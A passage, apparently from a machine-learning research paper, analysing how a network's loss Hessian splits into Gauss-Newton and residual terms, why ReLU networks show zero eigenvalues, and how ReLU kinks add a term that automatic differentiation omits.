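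The attribution of the bulk to E is more open to doubt. One argument for it was that G's rank is too low to change more than a small share of the eigenvalues. When the number of examples times the number of classes exceeds the number of parameters, a low rank is no longer guaranteed, and the attribution depends on measurements of G and E.

Some eigenvalues are zero because G and E are both zero along the same directions. In the regression network, suppose that all the weights and biases of the second layer are positive. Its ReLU units are then always active, so the output depends on these weights only through their products with the output weights, and many changes to the weights cancel out. For d = 10 and ten units in each hidden layer, at least 90 of the 231 eigenvalues are zero at almost every such point, even where E is not negligible. Replacing ReLU with GELU, which is not exactly linear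 for positive inputs, removes these zeros.

ReLU kinks can also add a third term to the Hessian of the expected loss, which the computed G and E both omit. For example, when ReLU(x − w) is averaged over a standard normal input x, its second derivative in w is the normal density at w, which is about 0.40 at w = 0. Automatic differentiation gives zero for each example, so averaging more examples still gives zero. The third term vanishes in Arjevani's two-cluster example for the same reason as E, but it need not vanish at other points. Attributions based on measurements of ReLU networks therefore apply to the computed Hessian, which may differ from the Hessian of the expected loss.
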